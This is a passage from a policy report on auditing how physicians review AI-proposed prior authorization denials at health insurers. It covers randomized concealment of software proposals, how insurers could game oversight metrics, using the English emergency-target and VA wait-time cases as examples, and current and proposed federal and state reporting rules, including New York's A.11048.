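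A pass mark can also mislead. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Inter-Rater Reliability* (2024) sets a goal of 90% for experienced staff and 85% for those in their first year. Anyone who falls short gets an improvement plan and another audit. If denial were the right answer in 90% of test cases, a reviewer who denied every case would score 90% but catch no wrong denials. The audit should therefore score wrong denials caught and correct denials upheld separately.

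Reviewers also know when they are taking an annual test, and they probably read more carefully then than during a busy workday. A test of how well they know the criteria doesn't have to include a wrong proposal from software, and without one it can't measure automation bias. Insurers could fix both problems fairly cheaply. They already write cases, keep answer keys and retrain staff who do badly, so the main change would be to put some of those cases in the ordinary queue with a proposed denial attached.

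### Hiding the software's proposal

An auditor can also test whether the proposal influences the reviewer's decision. When software proposes a denial, a computer randomly assigns the case to one of two groups. In one, the reviewer sees the usual file, including the proposal. In the other, the reviewer sees the same records without the proposal or anything that reveals it, such as a draft letter or a note from a nurse who saw it. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should contain similar patients, so a difference in denial rates too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the proposal.

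Suppose reviewers deny 70% of 200 cases when they see the AI's proposal and 55% of 200 when they don't. The estimated effect of seeing the proposal is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24, so the true effect could be small or very large. Narrowing the margin of error to plus or minus 3 points would take about 1,950 cases in each group.

The 15-point difference measures the proposal's influence on reviewers, which is not necessarily harmful. The software may have drawn attention to a good reason for denial that reviewers would otherwise have missed. To find out whether it did, specialists have to re-review both groups blind. Reviewers who saw the proposal issued 140 denials, and the others issued 110. If 35 of the 140 and 15 of the 110 were wrongful, showing the proposal added 20 wrongful denials and 10 correct ones. A plan with those results would find it hard to defend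 showing reviewers the proposal.

Once the insurer has changed its software, the experiment costs little to run, because reviewers would have decided these cases anyway. Re-reviewing the 250 denials adds to the cost, as does any extra time reviewers need without the proposal. The computer should decide separately for each case whether to hide the proposal, so that every reviewer sees some cases with it and some without. Hiding it only from a few reviewers for a week would not be enough, since they might work differently from their colleagues.

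Every patient still gets a decision from a physician, and the auditor can require the usual deadlines in both groups. Ethically, she may withhold the AI's proposal in a real case but should never substitute a false one. Showing reviewers made-up denials would reveal more about automation bias, but some patients would lose care because of it, so she should do that only in seeded cases. If early results show that seeing the AI's proposals leads reviewers to make many wrongful denials, the auditor should stop the experiment and have the plan reopen those cases.

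Even if an audit hides the software's proposals, physicians who receive only requests that failed automatic approval can guess that each proposal was a denial. The audit could mix in copies of requests that the software has already approved, so that physicians can no longer assume this. Those patients would keep their approvals whatever the physician decided. Reviewers who have worked with the software for years may also have learned to decide as it does, so a test that hides the proposals for a month could understate the software's influence.

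A result near zero could mean that reviewers think for themselves or that they make the same mistakes as the software. Re-review can show which is true, because only shared mistakes would leave many wrongful denials in both groups.

### Who should run the audit, and who should hold the data?

An insurer has good reasons to test its own reviewers, but a regulator shouldn't rely on the results, because the insurer could choose easy cases and loses money each time a specialist finds that it should have paid. The inspector general hired outside physicians and coding experts for the 2022 study, which seems the right model.

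MACPAC's *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024) reports that 13 of 37 surveyed states regularly review whether Medicaid plans' denials were clinically appropriate. Some use their own staff, while others use the external quality review organization that every state with Medicaid managed care must hire. Federal rules require these organizations to check plans' procedures at least every three years, but don't require them to check whether denials were clinically appropriate. The states that reviewed denials found inappropriate ones for hospital care, drug therapy and children's health screening.

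MACPAC recommended that Congress require such audits routinely in every state. The Congressional Budget Office said this would increase direct federal spending by less than $500 million over ten years, which is an upper limit, not a specific estimate. CMS had earlier declined to agree to a similar requirement proposed by the inspector general, Asser reported in HealthLeaders. States may be as short of expertise as they are of money. *Striking a Balance in Utilization Management*, from the Center for Health Care Strategies, says rigorous oversight requires substantial time, resources and expertise from states.

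CMS already audits samples of Medicare Advantage denials, but the inspector general noted in 2022 that the auditors did not calculate an error rate. They carried out 39 audits of 36 parent organizations in 2024, according to RISE's *CMS report offers insight into MA audits findings and lessons learned*, and fewer in 2025 because of a contract dispute. CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* advises insurers to audit their own medical-necessity decisions and to make sure that reviewers don't deny necessary care based on "abbreviated summaries of medical records". CMS could test whether reviewers rely on such summaries by planting cases whose summaries omit the decisive fact.

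The auditor, not the insurer, should draw the sample and keep the record of correct decisions. She needs a complete list of proposals and decisions, and the insurer has to preserve what the software proposed and what the reviewer saw. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* (June 2026) recommends that CMS collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. With that data, auditors would have much of the list without asking each insurer for it, and they could take more cases from services that appear to have problems. Nursing-facility stays would be an obvious choice, because insurers reversed nearly all the appealed denials of admission, according to the same office's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

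Insurers should have little time to change the files after learning which ones the auditor has chosen. CMS's *Program Audit Protocol and Data Request* (2020) gave them about an hour's notice of the 60 cases it would use to check their data. In the 2022 study, some insurers found their own mistakes while preparing files for the inspector general and reversed the denials. An auditor who counted only the denials still in force would have missed those errors, so she has to judge each decision as it stood before the insurer learned of the sample.

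An outside auditor can't run the other two designs alone, because seeded cases and hidden proposals have to pass through the insurer's software. A few of the insurer's technical staff will therefore know about the tests. Those staff should not manage the reviewers, and the auditor should assign the cases and keep the list of which ones are tests.

The auditor should also be careful with scores for individual reviewers. An insurer that already ranks its physicians by speed could use the scores to get rid of those who override the AI most often, and the scores would rest on too few cases to be fair. Each physician could see her own mistakes, since feedback may help her improve, while the insurer and the regulator receive only group results.

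## How could insurers or reviewers game these measures?

An auditor can hide which cases are tests, but insurers know how regulators calculate figures such as review time and override rate, and insurers supply most of the data. Once a penalty or bonus depends on a figure, they have a reason to improve it whether or not the reviews get better.

Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's writing on British monetary policy, holds that a measure stops measuring well when people make it a target. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in England's National Health Service, attributes this to people changing their conduct when they know somebody will use their data to control them.

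These measures can fail even if no one cheats. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that includes cases where the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. For example, careful reviewers may take longer, but requiring every reviewer to take longer won't necessarily make any of them more careful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

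Insurers could improve a figure without improving reviews in three ways:

- **Falsification:** The recorded number is untrue. A manager changes a review time from 15 seconds to six minutes.
- **Empty compliance:** The number is true but the purpose is missing. A reviewer keeps the file open for six minutes and reads her email.
- **Redefinition:** The number is true of a conveniently chosen set of cases. The insurer leaves batch-signed denials out of its average because it classes them as administrative.

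An auditor can expose falsification by comparing the insurer's records with an independent source. This comparison won't expose empty compliance, because the records are accurate. Redefinition may even be legal if the rule doesn't define its terms.

### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

From 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a target the government lowered to 95% in 2010. Hospitals that missed it could face fines, and some managers lost their jobs. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) analyzed 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. More than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU. Data from a major US hospital showed no similar spike in departures.

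The researchers give two reasons to doubt that staff produced the spike by writing down false times. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, a gap they could easily have closed by falsifying times. Admissions also jumped just before the limit, so doctors were making different decisions, not just recording different times. The extra patients used few resources once they reached a ward, which suggests that some were admitted just to meet the limit.

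Bevan and Hood describe cruder methods from the target's early years. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which delayed the start of the clock. Under a related target, hospitals had 12 hours to find a bed for each patient they admitted, and some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures for 2004/05, 96% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported waiting less than four hours.

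Patients seem to have benefited anyway. Gruber and colleagues estimate that, among the patients it affected, the target cut waits by 19 minutes and deaths within 30 days by 14%. The researchers had no data from before the target and no exempt hospitals for comparison, so they inferred from the pattern of waits what would have happened without it. If they are right, a measure that people game can still be worth having. That argument is weaker for a minimum review time, because a shorter wait can help a sick patient directly, while a longer review helps only if the reviewer spends the extra time on the file.

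### The waiting lists at veterans' hospitals

*Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, examined the VA hospital system in Phoenix. According to VA data, 226 new patients had waited an average of 24 days for their first primary care appointment. The investigators found that these patients had waited an average of 115 days, and that about 84% had waited more than 14 days, compared with 43% in the VA's data.

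Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official list, so the VA had not started counting their wait. The hospital system's leaders reported the understated waits in their performance appraisals, which affected awards and raises.

Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014) reports that superiors pressured schedulers to falsify waiting times. Some schedulers replaced the date a veteran had asked for with the next available one, recording a wait of zero days. But the investigators attributed most of the gap in the 226 cases to the time between the date the veteran wanted and the date staff created the appointment. The clock had started late, as it did for the patients in English ambulances. An insurer could shorten its reported turnaround time the same way, by starting the clock only when it considers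 a request complete.

It is less clear how much harm the delays did. The VA Office of Inspector General later reviewed 3,409 patients and could not conclude that delays had caused deaths, although it described troubling lapses in the care of 45 patients.

### Moves open to insurers and reviewers

The table lists one gaming tactic for each measure, except appeals, which has two. "Predicted" means that the incentives make a tactic plausible, whether or not an insurer has tried it.

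| Measure | Move | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Leave the file open before signing | Empty compliance | Predicted |
| Overturn rate at external review | Reverse weak denials before an independent body sees them | Empty compliance | Predicted, though the federal health department's inspector general has noted the incentive |
| Number of denials reversed | Make appeals difficult | Empty compliance | Health insurance: researchers say confusing letters deter appeals, but not that insurers intend this |
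| Override rate | Override proposals to deny cheap care | Empty compliance | Predicted for insurers; alleged in another sector, at English ambulance services |
| Specialty match | Have a matching specialist sign in bulk | Empty compliance | Health insurance: former Cigna doctors described bulk signing; using it to raise a match rate is predicted |
| Written reasons | Let software write patient-specific reasons that nobody checks | Empty compliance | Predicted |
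| Denial rate | Relabel denials as withdrawn, incomplete or partly approved | Redefinition | Health insurance: the Labor Department alleged something similar to "incomplete" at UMR; the others are predicted |
| Number of AI-proposed denials | Say that the software "routes" cases and does not propose denials | Redefinition | Health insurance: insurers use similar wording; using it to avoid a count is predicted |

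If a regulator flagged every denial signed in under a minute, a reviewer could open a file, answer an email and sign at 61 seconds. Review times would then cluster just above a minute, much as patients' departures from English emergency departments cluster just before the four-hour target. The cluster would show that reviewers were responding to the limit, but not what they did while the file was open.

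Quick reversals are harder to judge, because they help patients but also lower the share of appealed denials that an independent body overturns. Suppose patients appeal 1,000 denials, of which 600 were wrongful. If the plan upholds them all and the independent body then decides every case correctly, it overturns 60%. If the plan first reverses the 550 clearest mistakes, only 450 cases reach the independent body, 50 of them wrongful, and it overturns 11%, even though the original denials were just as bad. A regulator shouldn't discourage quick reversals, but they become a way of gaming the measure if the plan keeps issuing clearly wrongful denials because it expects few patients to appeal.

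Medicare's star ratings, which affect bonus payments to Medicare Advantage plans, have included a measure called "Reviewing Appeals Decisions". PQA, which works on quality measures for medication use, lists it among 12 measures that CMS proposed to drop, with this one to be dropped from the 2029 ratings. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that CMS removed appeals measures in its April 2026 final rule. CMS had observed that performance on many of the 12 was already very high. For appeals, a high score could mean that a plan's denials were sound or that it reversed the weak ones before they could lower its score.

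An insurer can make appeals harder without changing its overturn rate. If patients appeal 100 denials and win 80, the rate is 80%. If a confusing letter deters half of those patients, regardless of the merits of their cases, the insurer reverses 40 of 50. The rate is still 80%, but 40 patients who would have won an appeal go without the care.

Insurers can game an override rate with token overrides of low-cost denials, because the rate gives every case the same weight. An insurer that wants to show 50 overrides in 1,000 proposed denials would spend $2,000 if all 50 were for a $40 blood test, but $500,000 if they were for a $10,000 nursing-facility stay. English ambulance services faced a similar choice when they had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some moved their depots from rural areas to towns, where they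 could reach more patients in time.

Insurers can remove denials from the figures by relabeling them. Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests and would normally deny 100, fully or partly. It persuades doctors to withdraw 20, returns 20 as incomplete, and counts 20 partial denials as approvals, such as when it allows seven days of a 21-day stay. Its denial rate falls from 10% to 4%, although no patient gets any more care. A patient whose doctor withdrew the request may also have nothing to appeal. On a related problem, the American Hospital Association (2025) reports that a CMS rule finalized that April closed "loopholes" in Medicare Advantage appeals by explicitly defining which decisions patients can appeal.

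Insurers could lower a count of AI-proposed denials by saying that their software "routes" cases rather than recommends denials. If a law requires insurers to report every denial that software "recommended", a plan whose software only selects cases for human review could report zero.

### When reviewers approve too much

Pressure to look independent can also lead reviewers to approve care that the plan's rules don't support. Suppose an insurer's software proposes 10,000 denials and is wrong in 2% of them, or 200 cases. If a regulator required reviewers to override at least 10%, they would have to reject 1,000 proposals, at least 800 of which would be correct. A minimum override rate therefore makes more accurate software look worse, because careful reviewers would override fewer of its proposals.

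The placeholder admissions in England were a similar distortion. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by roughly 5%. If an insurer approved unsuitable treatments, it could harm patients as well as raise premiums, since unnecessary spinal surgery, for example, carries risks.

### Reducing the motive

Bevan and Hood expect the amount of gaming to depend on motive and opportunity. The most direct way to reduce the motive is to ban insurers from basing reviewers' pay on how many cases they decide or how often they agree with the software. Such a ban would cover the productivity bonuses that a former medical director described at Cigna, and it could be worded to also cover discipline for missing targets like naviHealth's.

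A ban on incentive pay would leave managers other ways to pressure reviewers. An insurer that pays a flat salary can still assign 200 cases for an eight-hour shift, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each, so a regulator would have to look at workloads as well as pay. The ban should also cover contractors. TechTarget reports that critics of WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI for prior authorization in six states, object to its potential incentives to deny care.

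Regulators can also reduce the incentive to game a measure by attaching less serious direct consequences to it. Bevan and Hood quote earlier researchers who called most indicators "tin openers rather than dials", because they prompt an inquiry without giving an answer. An insurer has less to gain from disguising short review times if they lead to an inspection of the files than if they lead straight to a fine. However, an insurer that knows inspectors would find problems still has a reason to disguise them.

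A lot of money can depend on such measures in Medicare Advantage. RISE reports that in May 2026 a federal court ruled against CMS in a dispute concerning 20 measures used in the star ratings of Clover, an insurer. Recalculating the ratings without those measures restored roughly $120 million in bonus payments. CMS has appealed.

### Reducing the opportunity

Regulators can pair measures so that gaming one worsens the other, as with the catch rate and the false-override rate. Similarly, a plan that reverses its weak denials before external review lowers its overturn rate in external review but raises its overturn rate in internal appeals. Review time and specialty match are a poor pair because a physician in the right specialty can do well on both just by leaving files open.

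Adding more measures doesn't help unless they cover what the insurer might sacrifice. England's ratings combined about 50 kinds of target, but Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up visits, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Redefining cases is harder when a plan must account for every request it received. A plan that received 1,000 requests should have to report separate totals for full approvals, partial approvals, denials, withdrawals, returned requests and cases still open, and those totals should add up to 1,000. Moving a case out of one category then makes another larger. The auditor also needs a source outside the plan's own list to find requests missing from it. In Phoenix, investigators found the 1,700 missing veterans through enrollment requests,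 helpline printouts and referrals. An insurance auditor could ask hospitals which requests they sent.

Insurers could avoid the count by saying that their software "routes" requests. To prevent this, the rule can classify a case as AI-assisted if software scored, sorted or summarized the request before a person decided it. Stacie Sutter, the billing executive who spoke of a "denial risk pathway", wants insurers to publish denial rates, overturn rates and turnaround times separately for requests that software routes to a clinician and those it doesn't. That would show the effect of routing, whatever the insurer calls it.

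Raw event logs are harder to manipulate than summaries because they preserve the whole pattern. An inquiry into English ambulance services found evidence that a third of them had "corrected" response times to below eight minutes. A plot of individual response times can show this as a spike at eight minutes, which an average would hide. An insurer can falsify a log too, so it should send the regulator a copy each day, before anyone knows which cases an auditor will choose. In Phoenix, staff had destroyed many of the helpline printouts, and investigators could not establish whether the veterans concerned ever got appointments.

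Penalties for bad data work only while the regulator keeps checking the data. CMS used to deduct a star from a plan's appeals measures when the plan's data on cases sent for independent review had integrity problems, and it later made some deductions proportional to the failure. According to AIS Health's *CMS Treats MA Plans to Suspension of Auto-Forward IRE Data*, CMS then suspended the data collection behind the proportional penalty for organizations it wasn't auditing, which relieved plans of that penalty.

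Unannounced audits give insurers less time to tidy their records. The VA's inspector general sent teams to hospitals without notice to reduce the risk that staff would destroy evidence, change data or rehearse their answers. In England, spot checks at 41 hospital organizations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Many errors may therefore be honest, and an auditor should check for intent before accusing anyone. Nobody audited the English figures systematically, according to Bevan and Hood, who suggest that a suspicious observer might think the government preferred not to look. A regulator who has promised the public better reviews could also be tempted not to look.

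A regulator would do better to publish the measures and keep the choice of files and dates secret than to keep both secret. Bevan and Hood give a reason for keeping the measures secret too, since they think that publishing measures made gaming worse by showing honest organizations what they lost by being honest. But American regulators have less freedom to keep measures secret when money is involved. In the Clover case, the court objected that CMS had adopted ten of the disputed measures without public notice and comment.

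### The burden on insurers

Insurers can reasonably object that these measures create work and that members will pay for it. The objection is weaker for event logs, which computers generate, than for anything a reviewer has to type. At the 2024 volume of denials, a new form that took one minute per denial would occupy about 34 full-time physicians across all Medicare Advantage insurers. The industry can afford that, but a ten-minute form would occupy about 340 and could leave reviewers with less time to read the files.

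Small plans would also find the fixed costs of new software harder to bear. A regulator could reduce that burden by collecting basic counts and existing logs for every case and asking for explanations only for a random sample. The sample should be large enough that reviewers can't safely assume a given case will be left out.

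## What do regulators collect now, and what has been proposed?

Hardly any regulator collects most of these measures, so insurers have had little reason to game them. Federal rules now make many insurers publish how often they deny requests and how quickly they answer, and a few states also ask about AI. Two identical New York bills contain the most direct attempt to measure what reviewers do with a file.

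### The first federal figures

The 2024 federal rule required insurers to post their first prior authorization figures by March 31, 2026. Besides overturn rates, insurers must list the services that need prior authorization and report the percentages of requests they approved and denied, the percentage they approved after extending the deadline, and the mean and median turnaround times. The rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and the federal Marketplace, but not prescription drugs.

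KFF collected the figures for the largest insurers in three markets.

| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rate, standard requests | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Denial rate, urgent requests | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Lowest insurer (standard) | Elevance, 5% | L.A. Care, 2% | GuideWell, 3% |
| Highest insurer (standard) | UnitedHealth Group, 17% | Independence Health Group, 23% | Centene, 25% |
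| Median turnaround, standard requests | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| Median turnaround, urgent requests | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |

These turnaround times are far below the 2025 legal limits of 14 or 15 days for standard requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. The 14-day limit in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care fell to seven days in 2026.

The 12% for Medicare Advantage is higher than KFF's figure of about 8% for 2024, when insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests. Part of the gap probably comes from KFF's switch to weighting insurers by membership, which also affected its overturn rates, though denials may also have risen. KFF found earlier that insurers with fewer requests per member deny a larger share of them. Suppose two insurers have equal membership, and one denies 5% of 1,000 requests while the other denies 20% of 200. Together they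 deny 7.5% of all requests, but the average weighted by membership is 12.5%.

### Defects in the published data

The rule requires percentages but not counts, so an insurer that denies 20% of its requests could be denying 200 requests or 200,000. KFF points out that a high denial rate can be a good sign. If an insurer requires prior authorization only where it has real doubts, it will deny a larger share of far fewer requests.

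"Gold card" programs, which exempt doctors whose requests an insurer nearly always approves, have a similar effect. Suppose an insurer denies 12 of 600 requests from reliable doctors and 88 of 400 from other doctors, for an overall denial rate of 10%. If it exempts the reliable doctors, the rate rises to 22%, although it denies 12 fewer requests.

The rule does not require a breakdown by service either, so a patient choosing a plan can't tell whether a 12% denial rate comes mostly from knee braces or from nursing-facility stays. A plan with sicker members may have a higher rate because it receives more of the requests that insurers often deny.

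Most insurers used their own formats instead of CMS's optional template. Some reported turnaround in hours and others in days. Some Marketplace insurers posted a single national average, which may not match the denial rate in a customer's state. KFF could not find CVS's Marketplace figures. Southwick (2026) reported in *Seeking clarity in prior authorization data from insurers* that the American Medical Association had also complained about trouble getting the information.

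### Why none of the required figures measures review

Even with better formatting, these figures would not show how carefully reviewers work. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves 850 and proposes to deny 150, and its reviewers override 30 of those proposals, so the denial rate is 12%. The next year the reviewers sign everything unread, and the rate rises to 15%. That is still below UnitedHealth Group's 17%, and nobody outside the insurer could tell whether the rise came from worse review, different patients or a stricter rule. Turnaround time would probably fall, which would look like better service.

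The median turnaround time is almost useless for judging how long denials take, because most requests are approved. With a denial rate of 12%, the median for all requests must lie between the 43rd and 57th percentiles of the approval times, whether the insurer took four seconds or two weeks over each denial. Since software may issue many of the approvals, the published median could largely reflect the software's speed.

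Turnaround times could show at most an upper limit on how long a reviewer spent on a denial, and only if insurers reported them separately for denials. The percentage of requests approved after an extension is also hard to interpret. An extension may mean that a reviewer asked for missing therapy notes, which would be a good sign, or that the request sat in a queue.

### What CMS has changed and what it proposes

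CMS revised its template in July 2026, and its *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* now states that figures do not count as public if they are behind a password or visitors can't reach them by ordinary navigation. A list of billing codes without descriptions doesn't satisfy the rule either. If a median is less than a day, insurers must report it in hours, because "0 days" could mean 20 minutes or 20 hours.

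In the template, CMS also tells insurers to measure turnaround time from when they receive a request. This makes it harder for an insurer to measure only from when it considers the file complete, although the template doesn't define when an incomplete request is considered received. Reporting counts is still optional, but CMS "highly" recommends it and specifies the numerator and denominator it expects for each percentage.

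A proposed rule would make the counts compulsory and also require insurers to report how many requests they still denied after an appeal (CMS, 2026). Outsiders could add those to the requests approved after appeal to get the number of appeals decided, and compare that with the number of denials. In the template's sample data, an insurer denies 10,000 requests, patients appeal 5,000 of those denials, and 3,000 appeals succeed. If every appeal was decided correctly, between 30% and 80% of the denials were wrongful, depending on how many of the 5,000 unappealed denials were. Nobody can calculate such a range from the percentages insurers must post today.

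The proposed rule would add separate figures for prescription drugs, starting in 2028 with data for 2027. It would not require a breakdown by service, and none of its new metrics concerns the reviewer or the software. CMS released the rule on April 10, 2026, and its web page *Prior Authorization API*, last modified on September 21, still called it a proposal.

More detailed data may come from Medicare Advantage. KFF reports that CMS has announced a pilot in which insurers can voluntarily report figures for particular types of service, and that the Trump administration intends to make detailed reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year. The data will not be available for several years. Since July 2026, states have had to include prior authorization figures, along with the total number of requests, in their annual Medicaid managed care reports to CMS. CMS publishes those reports in one place,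 so researchers will no longer have to search each plan's website.

### The bill in Congress

The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, H.R. 3514, would make Medicare Advantage plans report to the health secretary each year. The House Ways and Means Committee approved it 42–0 in July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Kelly applauds committee passage of bill to improve seniors' access to care*, 2026). The House passed it on December 2, and it now goes to the Senate, where a companion bill has more than 70 cosponsors (News India Times, *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access*, 2026).

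The proposal could also pass as part of a larger health-transparency bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee added it to that bill in July, according to National Law Review's *McDermott+ Check-Up* (2026).

According to KFF's August description of the bill, plans would have to report how many of certain requests they approved or denied "through the use of technology", such as AI. The committee replaced the original text in July (LegiList, *Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025*, 2025), so the version before the Senate may be different.

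If the clause remains, the count of denials could be useless. Insurers already maintain that AI never denies care, and a plan that takes this view would report zero. The count of approvals could be much more informative. Suppose a plan received 10,000 requests, reported that technology approved 7,000 of them, and denied 1,200 in total. Staff therefore decided the 3,000 requests that software did not approve, and they approved 1,800 (60%) of them.

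This is an override rate in the broad sense, so it has the weaknesses of any rate that includes requests that merely failed automatic approval. But it would be the first federal figure on what people do after the software finishes.

### What the states ask for

Some states collect better data than the federal government, but they don't ask about AI. In 2025 Massachusetts ordered insurers with fully insured health plans to submit counts of prior authorization requests for each kind of service, including prescription drugs. KFF reports that the state then banned prior authorization for many in-network services, including some that were often requested and had high approval rates, such as physical therapy. Iowa passed a law the same year requiring the insurers it regulates to submit annual data, which will be public. The law also makes them drop prior authorization for services that meet certain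 criteria.

Massachusetts removed the requirement for some reviews instead of trying to improve them. That is probably the best remedy where insurers approve nearly everything, since a requirement that produces few denials still delays care for every patient. This remedy doesn't help with nursing-facility stays, where insurers deny many requests and have a stronger case for reviewing them.

Maryland's HB 1563 provides for quarterly reports that flag the use of AI, and Washington's SB 5395 provides for a count of denials made with AI's help. A regulator could use either to choose which insurers to inspect, but neither gives an override rate, because that also requires the number of denials the software proposed. An insurer that reports 5,000 AI-aided denials might have overridden 1% of 5,050 proposed denials or 75% of 20,000.

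The counts also depend on what the law treats as AI. According to MACPAC, California, Illinois and Texas define automation to include programs that follow fixed rules, while Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. Cigna's PxDx compares codes with a list, and so did UMR's program for emergency claims. An insurer could use such a program for thousands of denials and report them in a state with a broad definition but not in a state with a narrow one. Advocates for patients and doctors told MACPAC they favor the broad definition for roughly this reason. Other people it interviewed worried that a broad definition would burden the use of very simple tools.

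Utah's SB 319 requires a reviewer to use independent medical judgment, and Alabama's SB 63 requires the decision to rest on the patient's own circumstances. A count of AI-aided denials can't show whether a reviewer did either. Utah's regulator would need evidence of what reviewers decide when they don't see the software's proposal, and Alabama's would need at least a sample of files.

According to MACPAC, Texas, California, Maryland and Nebraska require companies to make their automated tools available for audit on request. An inspector could test the software on past cases to estimate how often its proposals are wrong, which is needed to interpret how often physicians override them. But a state could inspect the software and still learn nothing about the physicians who sign its proposals. Audits also happen only if a state requests them, and several state Medicaid agencies told MACPAC that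 they lack the time and staff to develop oversight of automation.

### New York's bills

The New York State Assembly's A. 11048 would go further than any of these laws. The New York State Senate's S. 10241 has the same text. Every denial letter would have to include a signed statement from the reviewer giving:

- her name, National Provider Identifier, board certifications and specialty code;
- an attestation that she has enough expertise for the case and no conflict of interest;
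- the time she spent evaluating "the medical record or other information related to the review";
- whether she read a prepared summary or the patient's actual records.

The letter would also have to state whether the insurer used AI in the review and, if so, explain how in plain language. Separately, insurers would send data on how long reviewers spend before signing each denial to the superintendent of financial services, the state's insurance regulator.

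Under the bill, insurers would report review time for each case, so an average could not hide thousands of two-second denials. But the bill's two clauses describe that time differently. The letter would give the time spent on the record "or other information", which could include an AI-written summary. The data for the superintendent would cover time spent "examining an adverse determination", which might include reading the software's proposal and correcting the draft letter. An insurer could comply with both clauses and report two different times for the same case.

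The bill does not specify how to treat idle time or a batch of 50 signatures, or whether a computer or the reviewer should record the time. But the superintendent decides the form of the data and must write the rules to carry out the law. Those rules could require raw event logs and the number of pages in each file, so that the state could look for denials signed faster than anyone could read the file.

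A larger omission is that the bill would require insurers to report review times only for denials. If a reviewer overrides the software, the insurer would report nothing. The state therefore could not calculate an override rate or find out whether reviewers spend, for example, two minutes on the proposed denials they accept and 20 on those they reject.

Printing the review time in the denial letter would help patients decide whether to appeal. A woman who learns that the reviewer spent 12 seconds on her nursing-facility request has a good reason to do so, and most patients now aren't told the time. The figure could also mislead patients, because they wouldn't know how much the reviewer had to read. The eye doctor who needed only 25 seconds to read a short note and a vision test would look careless. Insurers would also know that patients, reporters and lawyers will see every figure, which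 would give reviewers a strong reason to leave files open after they finish reading.

The question about summaries is the most original part of the bill, but it is too simple. A reviewer who reads an AI-written summary and one page of a 140-page hospital record can truthfully say that she reviewed the actual record. A better form would ask whether she read the summary, whether she read the record, and which pages she opened.

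Under another clause, if the insurer's process starts with AI, the reviewer must "open and document" her review of the patient's individual clinical records before denying care. A letter admitting that she read only a summary could therefore be evidence of a violation, so few reviewers are likely to sign one. The clause will most likely lead reviewers to open the records more often, which is some improvement, but they can open a record without reading it.

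The required credentials would let outsiders calculate, from a large collection of letters, how often reviewers' specialties match the cases they review. The attestation adds little because reviewers judge their own expertise. The bill amends two laws and is inconsistent about who signs. The insurance law amendment refers to a "clinical peer reviewer", while the public health law amendment refers to a physician.

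Insurers would also have to test their AI for "safety and efficacy" and send the results to the superintendent at least twice a year. The state would have the results published within 30 days. The tests concern the software, not the reviewers. But the superintendent may set requirements for them, and could measure the software's error rate by asking specialists to decide a random sample of the cases the AI proposed to deny, without seeing its proposals. If the state also collected the number of overrides, it could work out the highest catch rate the insurer's reviewers could have.

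The bill's fines are small for a large insurer. An insurer would pay up to $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the violation was willful, with a limit of $500,000 a year. One that broke the rules in 10,000 denials in one year would pay at most $50 for each. The superintendent could also suspend or revoke the insurer's license, but regulators may hesitate to do that to a company with many members. Individual reviewers could also lose their licenses or pay up to $100,000 a year, a limit they would reach after 20 violations that weren't willful. Relative to their means, physicians would therefore risk more under the bill than the insurers that set their workloads.

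The Assembly bill was introduced on April 24, 2026 (LegiPlex, *New York Assembly Bill A11048*, 2026), and its Senate companion on May 8 (LegiPlex, *New York Senate Bill S10241*, 2026). Neither seems to have advanced since then, as LegiPlex listed no later action on either in June. If the bills don't pass before the legislative session ends with the year, sponsors would have to reintroduce them in 2027.

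### Disclosure to regulators

MACPAC's proposals for Medicaid are more modest. It found that no state it interviewed had or was planning a way to collect data on how automation affects prior authorization. Some said they might notice a new tool only if denial rates suddenly changed. This kind of monitoring would miss a tool that replaced careful reviewers with careless ones but left the number of denials about the same.

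The commission recommends that states amend their contracts to make plans disclose where they use automation and how they test and oversee it. It also wants CMS to explain how states can use powers they already have. For example, the state must visit a new plan for a "readiness review" before the plan starts work, and officials could use that visit to ask for a demonstration of the software and interview the staff who use it. CMS could give model questions to the outside organizations that check Medicaid plans, and the annual reports to CMS could include questions about automation.

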